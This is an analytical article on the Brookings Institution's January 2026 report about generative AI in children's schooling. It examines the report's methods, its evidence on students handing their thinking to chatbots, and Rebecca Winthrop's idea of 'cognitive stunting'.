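# The Brookings report of January 2026 on students handing their thinking to AI

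## The report, who made it and how

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect* is a 164-page report on generative artificial intelligence in children's education. The Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it on 14 January 2026. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The report concludes that the risks of generative AI to children's education currently overshadow the benefits. It puts first the risk that students hand their thinking to the software and their own mental abilities suffer as a result.

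Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. Winthrop directs the center, and journalists covering the report have mostly quoted her. Karim, then a student at the University of Virginia, joined Winthrop at the launch event to discuss the findings with the journalist Kara Swisher (Brookings, 2026).

### From task force to report

The work began in September 2024, when the center launched its Global Task Force on AI in Education during the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. The members came from governments, multilateral institutions, civil society, teacher organisations, philanthropy, business, and networks of students and families. They set out to conduct a premortem, a study in which people imagine how something could fail so that they can prevent it. As Brookings describes it, a team starts from a premise such as "it is 2035 and our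 project has failed" and asks why. Its members propose causes, discuss how each might happen, and group them. Then they work backwards to the present, choose the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now.

The task force chose this method because researchers and schools had studied what social media did to young people only after a generation had grown up with it. The task force did not want to wait ten years and write a postmortem on AI. Mishra (2026), a task force member, writes in *An AI Premortem* that schools are already living with the consequences of that delay and cannot risk waiting to find out whether the same thing happens with AI. Habits around AI in schools had also not yet set, so early advice had some chance of changing them.

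The premortem exercises started in December 2024. Interviews, focus groups and consultations ran from January 2025 into the autumn, with expert panels over the summer. A steering committee commented on a draft in September 2025, and the authors finished the text over the last months of the year.

A premortem biases its results somewhat towards risks, because people who start by assuming failure will come up with failures. The first of the report's two research questions was also only about the risks generative AI poses to children's education. The second was about how to prevent those risks while getting the most out of the benefits. One would therefore expect a long list of risks whether they were large or small. The method is good for finding out what could go wrong but much less useful for judging how likely each thing is, so the authors needed other evidence for that.

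### Participants and methods

That evidence came from people and from published research. The authors give a total of 505 participants in 50 countries, and they reviewed more than 400 articles and studies. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, a set of slides on the study, break the participants down as follows:

- more than 226 students, parents and educators in interviews
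- 71 experts in focus groups
- 232 people in consultations
- 21 education leaders and AI specialists on Delphi panels

These figures add up to at least 550, which is 45 more than the stated total. Leaving out the Delphi panellists still gives 529. The slides include no explanation for the difference and call the 505 "participations", while *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), the Spanish version of Brookings' official summary, refers to 505 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists. Most likely, some people took part in more than one way, say in an interview and later in a consultation, and the total counts each of them once. If so, 505 is the number of individuals and "participations" is the wrong word. The difference does not affect the verdict.

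The 505 people were spread thinly over 50 countries, about ten per country. That is enough to learn which worries and hopes recur, but not what share of children in any one country has suffered a given harm. Brookings also had a separate survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, of whom only 3% reported not using AI, according to fitzyhistory (2026), in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, a teacher's review of the report.

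A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer questions in several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part I*, a guide for teachers, adds that the answers are anonymous and that the panel aims for consensus on a complicated subject. Anonymity makes it easier for panellists to change their minds and harder for the most eminent of them to sway the others. The result is considered opinion, so if all 21 panellists had read the same few studies, their agreement would add little to those studies.

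William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center, an academic centre that checks think-tank research. According to the center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), he praised the report's breadth but found that its authors do not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. This is a serious gap in a literature review of 400 studies, because a randomised experiment, an opinion survey and a teacher's impression can all support the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust.

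The Brookings report covers only generative AI and only school-aged children and youth under 18. It treats children separately because a professional who uses ChatGPT is usually speeding up work that he or she has already mastered, whereas a student is supposed to be learning how to do the work. Research on adults, or even on university students, therefore bears on the report's claim only indirectly.

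### Offloading, and wide and narrow use

The central term in the report is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising what to buy. According to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), the authors give the examples of calculators and of keyboards, which reduced the need for handwriting. In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), Winthrop gives an older example, the written word, which spared people from having to keep everything in their heads.

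Offloading mental work isn't harmful in itself, since nobody worries much about shopping lists, but students' use of AI differs in two ways. First, students may hand over work they haven't yet learned to do, as when a seven-year-old with a calculator skips learning the arithmetic an adult already knows. Second, a calculator takes over one narrow kind of task, while a chatbot can supply an essay's idea, outline, argument and finished prose, and can also do the chemistry homework.

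Burns and colleagues also base much of their argument on a distinction between wide and narrow use of AI. Wide use is open-ended, unguided use of general chatbots and AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner). Winthrop calls these products, when used this way, "give-me-the-answer machines". Narrow use is limited use of AI with checked content and sound teaching around it. Winthrop's example, from an interview in Vilcarino's *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School* (2026), is an interactive textbook. A child who has read a paragraph several times and still doesn't follow it asks the software to explain it another way.

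The distinction between narrow and wide use is helpful, but each term covers several things at once. Narrow use combines a restricted tool, vetted material and a teacher's plan. Plenty of real use falls in between. A motivated sixteen-year-old who asks an ordinary chatbot to quiz her on the French Revolution is using a general product without a teacher, which makes it wide use, but she is still doing the thinking herself. When narrow use turns out well, the two labels don't help identify which part was responsible.

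### How many children use AI

By 2025 most teenagers in the countries with survey data had tried generative AI. The authors collected these figures from national surveys:

| Country | Ages | Finding | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 9–17 | 58% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
| Australia | 14–17 | 94% have used a generative AI tool | 2025 |
| Singapore | 13–17 | 80% use generative AI at least weekly | 2024 |
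| South Korea | 13–19 | 95% have used ChatGPT | 2024 |
| Taiwan | Junior and senior high school | 58% use AI at least weekly | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | 13–18 | 67% have used generative AI | 2025 |
| United States | 13–17 | 91% have used generative AI in their personal life | 2025 |

These numbers can't be used to rank countries, because some cover anyone who has ever opened ChatGPT, others cover weekly users, and the Argentine survey included nine-year-olds. For the report's purposes, the weekly figures from Singapore and Taiwan are more useful than the larger ones, since someone who has used a tool once may not depend on it.

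Other American surveys cover school more directly. Vilcarino cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, which found that 86% of students and 85% of teachers used AI to some extent in the 2024–25 school year. In College Board surveys, 69% of high school students said they regularly used AI tools to find information and 54% used them to answer questions. *We're Raising the First AI Generation. They're Pushing Back*, by humanistxyz, reports a later Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey of Generation Z in which use held steady, but the share who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%.

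The report notes that ChatGPT use drops in the summer. Michael Horn, who teaches at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, described the same pattern in June 2026 at the Brookings webinar *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning*, saying that use rises when schools are in session. This suggests that people use ChatGPT for schoolwork a good deal. The pattern doesn't show whether students are having a proof explained or copying it out, and it presumably reflects use by university students as well as children. It does fit a remark by a member of the task force's steering committee: "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." A school that keeps AI out of its lessons may still receive homework written by AI.

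### Benefits, risks and the verdict

Burns and colleagues list six benefits. The first is access to education for children who have little or none. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban bar girls from schooling beyond the primary years, one programme has used AI to digitise the national curriculum and send lessons over WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English. The second is saving teachers time. Teachers who use AI save nearly six hours a week, according to one American study. The third is better learning outcomes, especially in reading for second-language learners and in writing. The fourth is lessons and feedback fitted to the individual student. The fifth is accessibility for students with disabilities. Winthrop mentions children with aphasia, a language disorder, who can now speak in class through a synthetic copy of their own voice. The sixth is assessment that is quicker and shows students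 what they still need to work on.

They also list six risks:

- **Cognitive development:** offloading, disengagement, and declining knowledge, reading, writing and critical thinking.
- **Social and emotional development:** loneliness, and attachment to chatbots that flatter their users.
- **Trust:** teachers doubt that students wrote their essays, and students doubt that teachers wrote the assignments or read the answers.
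- **Safety:** loss of privacy, sexualised content and harassment, and surveillance.
- **Dependence:** students come to rely on AI for more and more, in a cycle that reinforces itself.
- **Inequality:** free tools tend to be the least accurate, so poorer schools get worse information.

Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* lists six benefits and six risks but does not treat them as balanced, because "the risks of AI differ in nature from its benefits". Most of the benefits are improvements to learning that is already under way. To benefit from a better worksheet or a patient automated tutor, a child has to be able to concentrate, reason, put up with difficulty and believe what a teacher says. The risks threaten those abilities, so where the harm occurs, the benefits shrink too, and adding one or two more benefits would not make up for it. The report gives the example of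 trust. Once students and teachers stop trusting each other, AI-enhanced teaching materials lose much of their benefit.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the harm being real and common, which it cannot establish. It also applies to some benefits better than others. A teacher who saves six hours does so whether or not the students can think. For an Afghan girl who would otherwise have no secondary schooling, the risk of a diminished education matters very little. The authors partly allow for this by saying that the danger of overreliance applies only to communities with regular access to AI.

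The authors state on their slides that the benefits appear to come from narrow use and the risks from wide use. The verdict is therefore largely a judgement about which kind of use prevails today, and the authors say it holds "at this point in its trajectory". A headteacher who permitted only narrow use could accept everything in the report and still expect AI to help the school, though students might use it more widely at home. The authors call the damage so far "fixable" and close with twelve recommendations. Penuel faulted their reluctance to decide whether future benefits can outweigh the current risks.

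### Thin evidence, and the record of earlier technology

Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education* reports that the authors acknowledge there is little rigorous, longitudinal evidence (research that follows the same students over years) on how AI affects learning and well-being, and that nobody, "not even AI's creators", can fully predict its dangers or benefits. They expected some of their information to be out of date by publication. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a commentary published to accompany the report, describes it as the start of a conversation and says it isn't meant to be the last word.

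Because AI does not yet have a long record, the report draws on the record of earlier technology. One of its premises is that adopting a new technology does not by itself improve education. (The other two are that children learn through relationships, and that schools serve social and civic purposes as well as academic ones.) The report cites international studies in which school systems that spent heavily on technology did not necessarily get better results. It also cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper on 3G, the generation of mobile networks that put usable internet on phones. The paper covers 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. According to the report, the spread of 3G coverage between 2000 and 2018 led to statistically significant declines in mathematics, reading and science scores, and also in students' social relationships and sense of belonging.

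That is good evidence against the assumption that more connection means more learning. It applies to AI only by analogy, and it isn't really about classroom technology either, since a phone signal reaches children everywhere and no teacher decides what they do with it. It resembles what the authors call wide use. Andreas Schleicher described a similar split at the June 2026 webinar. He directs education and skills at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. In OECD data, students' performance falls steeply in every country as their use of technology for leisure rises, but barely changes with their use of it for work that a teacher directs. Schleicher added that the leisure figures can't establish what causes what, because students who are already struggling may be more likely to turn to their phones.

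## How the report says handing thinking to AI harms children

Nobody has yet followed children who use chatbots for long enough to see how their thinking turns out, so the authors' main worry depends on a causal argument. They set it out on page 56, in a passage that Winthrop quoted in her May 2026 commentary for Brookings. A student hands some thinking to AI, gets better grades, and saves time and effort, so the student depends on AI more, hands over more, and ends up with what the authors call "cognitive decline". The authors credit this progression to the study's participants, who were explaining what they saw around them, and did not get it by measuring students.

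The authors call the cycle a "positive feedback loop", where positive means only that each round strengthens the next. The term "doom loop" comes from NPR's news story about the report. In the Fortune article *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, Roytburg (2026) writes of a "measurable decline in critical thinking skills", but the authors mention no measurement in the passage. AVID Open Access points out that in their chapter heading the authors write only that AI "can" diminish learning if students overuse it without guardrails. In *The Great Unwiring*, a podcast from the same organisation, Beckermann (2026) lists the conditions in which the authors expect the most harm: adults supervise very little, AI replaces thinking or human contact, and nobody has prepared the students to use it well.

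### One term of essays

Owen, an invented student, is fourteen and has six English essays to write in a term. He writes the first one himself. It takes four hours, most of which he spends working out what he thinks about *Macbeth*, and he gets a C. He leaves the second until the night before, so he asks ChatGPT for an outline and fills it in. That takes ninety minutes, and he gets a B. For the third he asks for the whole essay, changes some of the words, and gets an A− for half an hour's work. He does the same with the fourth. When he tries to write the fifth by himself, he can't get past the opening sentence, so he opens ChatGPT after twenty minutes, and he doesn't try to write the sixth himself.

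| Link in the cycle | Owen | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The student hands over a task | Outline, then whole essays | Observed: students report it in surveys and interviews |
| Grades rise and time falls | C to A−, four hours to half an hour | Mostly observed: AI improves the essay, and students report the grades |
| The student relies on AI more | Essays three to six | Students and teachers report it, but the cause is an inference |
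| The student practises less | No argument of his own since the first essay | True by definition for the work he hands over |
| The ability suffers | Worse at arguing than he would have been | Inferred, at least over years |
| The student needs AI more | Stuck on the fifth essay | Students report it, but the cause is an inference |

Rising grades hide the problem. At the June 2026 Brookings webinar, Schleicher explained that before AI, a student who could solve a quadratic equation had learned something, but students can now complete such tasks without learning from them. Most bad study habits eventually lower a student's grades, but Owen's have risen from a C to an A− in a few weeks, so his teacher has no reason to step in.

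The report's argument combines two cycles. In one, AI gets Owen a good result for little work, so he uses it again. In the other, Owen loses practice, gets weaker, and so needs AI. The first can continue without the second, because he would still use AI to get an A− for half an hour's work even if his own writing were as good as ever. Growing use of AI is therefore weak evidence that anyone's thinking has suffered.

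His trouble with the fifth essay could also have several causes. He may have lost some skill, lost confidence because he now compares his first sentence with ChatGPT's, or come to resent spending four hours on something he can finish in thirty minutes with its help. Researchers can partly separate these causes by testing students without AI, but good studies are scarce. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools, of which only 20 were high-quality causal studies of learning outcomes.

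How much practice Owen loses depends on what he hands over. By handing over the outline, he skipped planning the argument but still had to write every sentence. The loss also depends on how useful the struggle was. Bellwether, an American education nonprofit, uses the common term "productive struggle" for work just beyond what a student has mastered, with timely feedback and chances to try again. It acknowledges that not all difficulty helps. Four hours alone with *Macbeth* and no feedback may have been partly wasted, and a few hints from a chatbot might have made them more useful. The report's argument is strongest when AI replaces all of the student's effort.

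### What keeps the cycle going

In their commentary for Brookings, the authors blame the cycle on AI's ease of use and the good grades it brings, people's tendency to take shortcuts, and schooling in which students complete assignments in exchange for grades.

Cheating used to take more effort. Roytburg says a student in the 1980s had to beg a clever older sibling for help or get hold of the answer key, which was sometimes more work than doing the homework. Now the student can paste the question into a chatbot and copy out the answer. Software companies have added study modes that are meant to make students think, but students can still use the ordinary chatbot instead. *About AI and Kids* (2026), a text from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, repeats Winthrop's comparison of this to putting Oreos next to broccoli and expecting children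 to reach for the broccoli.

Grades give even students who want to learn a reason to use AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *AI Is Breaking Education. Rebecca Winthrop Has the Blueprint to Fix It*, the host compares this to doping in cycling, where an honest rider loses to one who cheats. Classmates' use of AI can also draw in a student who never wanted a shortcut. Winthrop told humanistxyz about a high school student who did her own work while her classmates used AI. The teacher took their answers as a sign that the class understood the material and moved on quickly, so the student fell behind and felt she needed AI to catch up.

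The report's third cause, students' liking for shortcuts, explains less. According to fitzyhistory, page 58 states that "humans have evolved to cognitively offload", so students take shortcuts when they can. Schleicher made a similar point at the webinar, saying that the brain evolved to save energy and people will always trade autonomy for convenience. This may well be true, but it was just as true of students in 1985. Shortcuts have become easier since then, though not every student takes them. The high school English teacher who wrote *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly* explains to classes that AI cuts short the learning process, and estimates that around three-quarters of the students have understood this. The same teacher has students write all essays in class, on paper, from questions they haven't seen, so the explanation isn't solely responsible.

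### Passenger mode and the flywheel

Motivation, then, should strongly affect which students get caught in the cycle. Burns and colleagues describe it using the term "passenger mode" from *The Disengaged Teen*, a book by Winthrop and Jenny Anderson that sorts students' engagement with school into four modes. Students in passenger mode coast and do the minimum, those in achiever mode chase top grades, those in resister mode refuse to take part, and those in explorer mode follow their curiosity. The report says passengers have "effectively dropped out of learning" while still turning up. The slides by Burns and colleagues list "Expanding passenger mode" straight after AI's risks to cognitive development.

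*The Disengagement Gap* (Winthrop, Shoukry and Nitkin, 2025) reported on the modes before the AI study came out. CSTA's discussion of their results, which has the same title and is for computer science teachers, puts 43–44% of students in passenger mode and 38% in achiever mode. Winthrop says fewer than 4% of middle and high school students are regularly in explorer mode. She also said at the webinar that achievers end up using technology much as passengers do, because they care about the grade and not how they get it. If so, around four in five students have a motive to do what Owen did, including many whom teachers worry about least.

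*About AI and Kids* offers these figures as proof that students were disengaged before AI arrived. But it dates the survey of more than 65,000 American students to 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so the figures aren't a clean baseline. Passenger mode also makes the effects of AI harder to measure. Bored students probably learn less and use AI more, so heavy users would score worse than light users even if AI did them no harm.

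The authors extend the cycle to what they call a "flywheel effect", after the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning. Dependence that starts with homework spreads to personal decisions and daily life. By the end of term Owen might ask ChatGPT how to answer a friend's text, and later whether to stay friends. The authors say parents and teachers confirm that this is already happening. *AVID Open Access* explains the same effect through trust, saying that students see less reason not to ask as the answers get better.

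The figures that accompany this claim support it less than they appear to. *About AI and Kids* says students are "turning to" AI for schoolwork (66%), friendships (42%), relationships (43%) and romantic life (19%), citing American survey data in the report. The friendship and romance figures appear to come from a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which, according to NPR, students answered for themselves "or someone they know". A whole class could therefore answer yes because of one classmate's relationship with a chatbot. Even accurate percentages from a single survey couldn't show that students used AI for homework first, because a lonely teenager may start with a companion chatbot and use AI for essays later.

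### Why the authors think adults are different

On page 57, which fitzyhistory quotes at length, the authors argue that the many adults who are pleased with the results of handing work to AI are no guide to how it affects children. Professionals use AI to speed up work they have already mastered. For students, "the situation is fundamentally reversed", because they hand over the practice that would have given them that mastery.

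A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to draft a contract has already written hundreds, so she loses little by skipping one and notices when a clause is missing. Owen has written one essay on *Macbeth*. He loses a sixth of his term's practice each time he hands an essay to ChatGPT, and he can't tell whether its reading of the play is any good. The authors call AI a "cognitive partner" for the lawyer and, as Piedmont Exedra reports, a surrogate for most young people.

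The report also gives a biological reason. Children's brains are still going through neural pruning, which removes little-used connections between nerve cells and strengthens heavily used ones. On this view, missing practice at fourteen does more harm than missing it at forty. The general idea is standard neuroscience, but it doesn't establish how much practice a child needs, or whether practice missed one year can be made up the next. Winthrop said at the webinar that nobody knows how many moments of effortful learning a young person needs before they can think independently.

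Tech Brew (2026) objects that if AI weakens young brains, it is hard to argue that adults are immune. Much of the report's argument supports this objection, because it depends on whether people have mastered the material and only partly on their age. A forty-year-old learning accountancy with a chatbot is in Owen's position. A sixteen-year-old who can already factorise quadratics loses almost nothing by handing over the thirtieth exercise, and some students told Winthrop that they use AI this way, for material they already know. Adults also get rusty at things they stop doing. The contrast between adults and children is a good rule of thumb, because most of what schools set is new to the students. For a particular piece of homework, it is better to ask whether the student can already do it.

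### The alarm over earlier tools

People have worried about tools for thinking since at least Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing could weaken memory and give people the appearance of wisdom without the substance. Education Futures' *Is AI making humans “cognitively lazy”?* traces the same fear through printing, the telephone, calculators and the internet, and concludes that research doesn't support claims of a broad decline in memory or intelligence. Learners adapted, and once calculators had spread, maths teaching moved from hand calculation towards concepts. Offloading can even help, since students who save their notes free up attention and often learn the next topic better.

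Narrower abilities did suffer. People who navigate by GPS remember routes less well than people who find their own way. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner showed in 2011 that people who expect a computer to store information remember where to find it better than the information itself. These losses have been small and specific, and most people have been happy to accept them.

In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Winthrop again answers that a chatbot takes over many kinds of work, while a calculator takes over one small kind. The report says language models have moved into "domains previously requiring uniquely human cognitive processes". Stanford SCALE writes that ten years ago a child could look something up on Google while writing an essay, and now AI software will write the essay.

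This is a good answer to the claim that learners will adapt as they always have. Schools coped with the calculator by moving students on to work it couldn't do. But if Owen's teacher stops giving marks for prose and marks the argument instead, ChatGPT can supply the argument. If she marks his judgement of sources, ChatGPT can supply that too. It isn't obvious what a fourteen-year-old could move on to that AI can't do.

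The answer is weaker as evidence of harm. It shows that a student could now avoid nearly all mental effort, but not that many students do, or that their thinking gets worse beyond the skill they skipped. Winthrop also points out that teachers kept teaching arithmetic after the calculator arrived. Schools can make the same choice about essays by having students write them in class. They can also choose which tasks students hand to AI. Education International's *AI and cognitive offloading* recommends using AI to remove extraneous load, meaning effort that teaches nothing about the subject, so that students have more attention for the subject itself. Owen could let ChatGPT format his bibliography and still understand *Macbeth* just as well. The history of earlier tools gives no reason to relax about AI, but it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on what schools require students to do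 themselves.

### From decline to stunting

Winthrop no longer thinks "offloading" and "decline" are the right words for the problem. In her May 2026 commentary for Brookings, she explains that she and her co-authors debated what to call it and chose those terms because participants described it that way. But children can't offload a skill they don't have, she argues, and decline usually means the loss of function that comes with age, while children are still developing. She now prefers "cognitive stunting", a term she first used publicly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, the month the report came out.

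The comparison is with physical stunting, in which a child who gets too little nourishment doesn't grow as tall as they should. Similarly, a child who does too little effortful thinking, because a chatbot keeps supplying ideas and answers, may never fully develop the ability to think critically.

Decline and stunting would look different in test results. Suppose researchers gave the same test of reasoning every year, without AI, to three students who began level. Two of them started handing most of their schoolwork to AI at thirteen. The scores are invented:

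| | Age 12 | Age 13 | Age 14 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual growth | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Decline | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Stunting | 40 | 50 | 53 | 56 |

A student with stunting still improves every year, so her parents could compare this year's essay with last year's and be satisfied. The harm appears only when she is compared with other students her age, which is why Winthrop wants something like the height charts that American paediatricians have used since 1977. A low reading on those charts is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis.

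Winthrop suggests that Congress hold hearings or ask for a study of whether anyone could track cognitive stunting. One place she suggests starting is the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for each age that doctors and researchers use on people from seven to over 85. Another is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows more than 10,000 young Americans. She leaves open whether these are sensitive enough or whether someone must design a new measure.

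Telling stunting from decline takes raw scores from the same child over several years, because a score that only compares a student with others of the same age would fall in both cases. The norms have to come from children who didn't grow up with AI. Otherwise, if almost everyone's growth slows, the average slows too and each child looks normal. Slow growth might be only a delay that the student makes up once she starts doing her own work again, and researchers would have to keep testing into adulthood to find out. Low scores could also have other causes. Winthrop mentions social media and a lack of sleep or exercise. Boredom is another possibility, since a student in passenger mode may not try hard on a test that doesn't count.

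"Stunting" is a better word than "decline" for what happens to Owen, who was only beginning to learn to write an argument. "Decline" would fit a seventeen-year-old who writes well but could get worse after letting ChatGPT do it for two years. Offloading is something students visibly do, whereas stunting is an injury, and using the word makes it easy to forget that nobody has yet measured that injury. In May, Winthrop asked "what if" something like physical stunting was happening to children's thinking. In her interview with humanistxyz, after the summer's graduation ceremonies, she said that cognitive stunting was "already in full swing". She may turn out to be right, but she had no measurement of it.

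## What students, teachers, parents and experts told the researchers

The authors have a great deal of testimony instead of a measurement, and they quote it throughout the report. Journalists have repeated a few of the quotations many times. Some of them describe damage to students' thinking, but others describe laziness, boredom at school or worry about the future.

### What each group said

The best-known quotation comes from a student: "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain." Burns and colleagues put it on their slide about cognitive development, and GBH and Roytburg quoted it in news stories. The student describes offloading and its appeal but doesn't mention finding anything harder since. Other students came closer to reporting harm. According to *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation*, a summary of the report by the digital education programme ProFuturo, many students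 admitted that AI had made them more passive, because they trusted it to produce accurate results with little effort from them.

*AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly* reproduces a passage in which another student, in secondary school, sums up the experience of school as "memorize, recite, forget". If that is accurate, students who hand such work to ChatGPT lose less than the report assumes, because the work didn't involve much thinking. Some students were grateful for AI. One, quoted on the slides, said learners in their country lacked the knowledge available elsewhere and could now "catch up just like learners in other countries".

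Teachers made the most alarming claims. "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems," one told the researchers, according to Roytburg. This is obviously an exaggeration, and the teacher doesn't compare these students with those from before ChatGPT. Teachers in several countries were more specific. According to ProFuturo's summary, they said students no longer try a problem themselves before putting it to a chatbot, and are less curious than they were. Others worried that novice writers, students who dislike writing and even those who enjoy it may come to rely on AI and never learn to form a logical argument.

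One teacher said, "We are not using our brains to think," and then, "We are completely addicted." Burns and colleagues put this on their slide about students' dependence on AI, so they evidently took "we" to include students. But the teacher could have meant a class, the staff or people in general. If "we" includes the teacher, the quotation is evidence that adults become dependent too, which fits badly with the report's claim that adults are mostly safe because they have already mastered their work.

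In the most specific reports, teachers described a "digitally induced amnesia", Roytburg writes, in which students couldn't recall the information in work they had submitted, because they had never committed it to memory. A teacher can check this by asking a question or two. But "amnesia" is the wrong word. Owen, the fourteen-year-old in the example above, couldn't explain what his third essay on *Macbeth* argued, because he had barely read it. His memory would be fine, but he would have learned nothing from the assignment.

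*New Study Finds AI in Schools Is Undermining Kids’ Social and Intellectual*, an article on the technology news site Futurism, gives a stronger version, in which students start to forget things they had learned in class because the AI retains the information for them. This would be much harder for a teacher to spot, because students were already forgetting most of what they learned in class long before 2022. Neither article says how many teachers described either kind of forgetting.

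Parents appear less often in the published quotations about thinking. The report's flywheel claim draws on remarks by parents and teachers that students use AI for "everything". The parent quoted on the slides feared that a son might come to confide in an AI platform more than in his family. Experts tended to offer comparisons, and one called AI the "fast food of education".

### How many people named the risk

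The researchers also sorted the risks that participants named and showed the results by group. fitzyhistory gives the percentages for harm to thinking and some of those for safety, and the slides give the size of each group.

| Group | People in group | Harm to thinking | Number, if a share of people | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% | 44 | – |
| Parents | 41 | 46% | 19 | 3% |
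| Teachers | 117 | 44% | 51 or 52 | 6% |
| Experts | 72 | 18% | 13 | 27% |

Published accounts differ on what these percentages measure. Futurism writes that 65% "of students surveyed" expressed concern, which makes the percentages shares of people. fitzyhistory writes that 65% of students identified harm to thinking as the primary risk, which makes them shares of first choices. They could also be shares of responses, meaning that 65% of all the risks students mentioned were about thinking.

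Unless fitzyhistory misread the chart, the percentages can't be shares of everyone in each group. The students, parents and teachers in the table add up to 226, the number of interviewees on the slides, so the group sizes almost certainly count people. No whole number of the 41 parents rounds to 3%, because one is 2.4% and two are 4.9%. No whole number of the 72 experts rounds to 27% either, because 19 is 26% and 20 is 28%.

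The percentages could be shares of the people who answered, if a few parents and at least one expert didn't answer. They seem more likely to be shares of responses, because the report uses those elsewhere. According to fitzyhistory, it says that 78% "of teacher responses" described using AI mainly for productivity. The teachers' other percentages also fit this reading. Piedmont Exedra reports that nearly one in five teachers worried about students' well-being and 16% about the loss of trust. With 44% for thinking and 6% for safety, that comes to about 85%, which leaves a plausible 15% for the report's two remaining risks, dependence and inequality. If these were shares of teachers, and each teacher could name several risks, the total would probably be well over 100%.

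It is reasonable to say that when these students talked about what was wrong with AI, they talked mostly about thinking, but not that 65% of them, or 44 students, were worried about their thinking. The true number could be higher if most students mentioned it once among other worries, or lower if some students brought it up repeatedly.

The overall split of 56% harms to 44% benefits more likely describes how often participants mentioned each than how many people were for or against AI, because one person could mention both. A mother might worry about homework and like the help with reading, for example. The premortem was also biased towards risks, so the 56% is weak evidence that participants thought AI was bad for children on balance.

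The groups are small. Of the 68 students, 65% named the risk, but even if they were a random sample, the true figure among students in general could be anywhere from 54% to 76%. For the 41 parents, the range would be about 31% to 61%. Chance might then explain the gap between students and parents, but not the gap between students and teachers.

### Why experts named it less often

fitzyhistory's explanation is that the experts have a different threat in mind. On this view, they notice dangers to safety that parents and teachers aren't following, while students are the real experts on what AI does to learning. This is fitzyhistory's own inference, but there is probably something in it. People who regulate or build software deal with data breaches and surveillance at work. A parent may never hear that a company has leaked a child's data, whereas a student does homework every evening and knows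 who wrote it.

The counting method may explain as much of the difference between experts and students. If the percentages are shares of responses, an expert who names risks in all six of the report's categories devotes one-sixth of the answer, or 17%, to harm to thinking. The figure for the whole group is 18%, so all 72 experts could have named harm to thinking and it would still look like a minor concern. Safety may have reached 27% because experts listed several safety problems, such as breaches and surveillance. By contrast, if a student complains only about homework, 100% of that student's answer is about thinking.

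So the comparison across groups is much less informative than it looks. The experts talked more about safety than about thinking, but that doesn't show they were less worried about thinking than the students were, let alone that they had looked at the evidence and found the danger exaggerated.

### The survey of 303 teachers

Brookings' separate survey of teachers in the United States and India was about the teachers' own use of AI. The 3% who said they didn't use it come to about nine people. fitzyhistory quotes the other answers from page 38 of the report:

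- 27% were "beginning to explore" AI
- 37% were "trying a few things"
- 34% were "regularly integrating" it into their teaching
- 24% were creating specific AI activities
- 17% were training or supporting colleagues

These percentages add up to 139%, so teachers could choose more than one answer. About a third used AI regularly, far fewer than the 97% suggested by the low figure for non-use. Teachers interested in AI may also have been more likely to fill in a survey about it. fitzyhistory was surprised by the result and is wary of generalising from a small sample in two countries.

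The survey helps put the teachers' complaints in context, though it contains no evidence on whether students are losing the ability to think. The Brookings report describes teachers as enthusiastic users of AI, so the alarm in the interviews probably doesn't come only from people who dislike the technology. But teachers who like using AI to write worksheets could hold almost any view of what it does to a fourteen-year-old's essays.

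### What people can notice

The Brookings Institution's *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), the Chinese version of the official summary, explains that the researchers relied on interviews because the field is at an early stage and people still need to understand how schools are actually using AI. They therefore concentrated on the experiences of children and the adults around them. This was a sensible way to begin, because test scores would not have revealed that some students suspect their teachers no longer read their work, or that some say they have become passive.

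Interviews are good evidence of what people do, notice and fear. If students in many countries independently say that they paste questions into a chatbot and copy out the answers, we can believe them, because students know whether they wrote their own essays. Their teachers can add that students can't discuss the essays afterwards. Together, these accounts support the first steps of the report's argument, that students hand over work and lose the practice it would have given them.

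These accounts are much less reliable about the later steps, in which the student's abilities suffer. Students can't see how well they would have reasoned if they had never used ChatGPT. A teacher who says that this year's class can't reason is comparing it with a memory of earlier classes, which differed in other ways. This year's students may have missed months of primary school during the pandemic, and most have had phones for longer. They may also be trying less hard at assignments they regard as pointless. The teacher may be right that they are worse at arguing, but any of these differences could be the cause.

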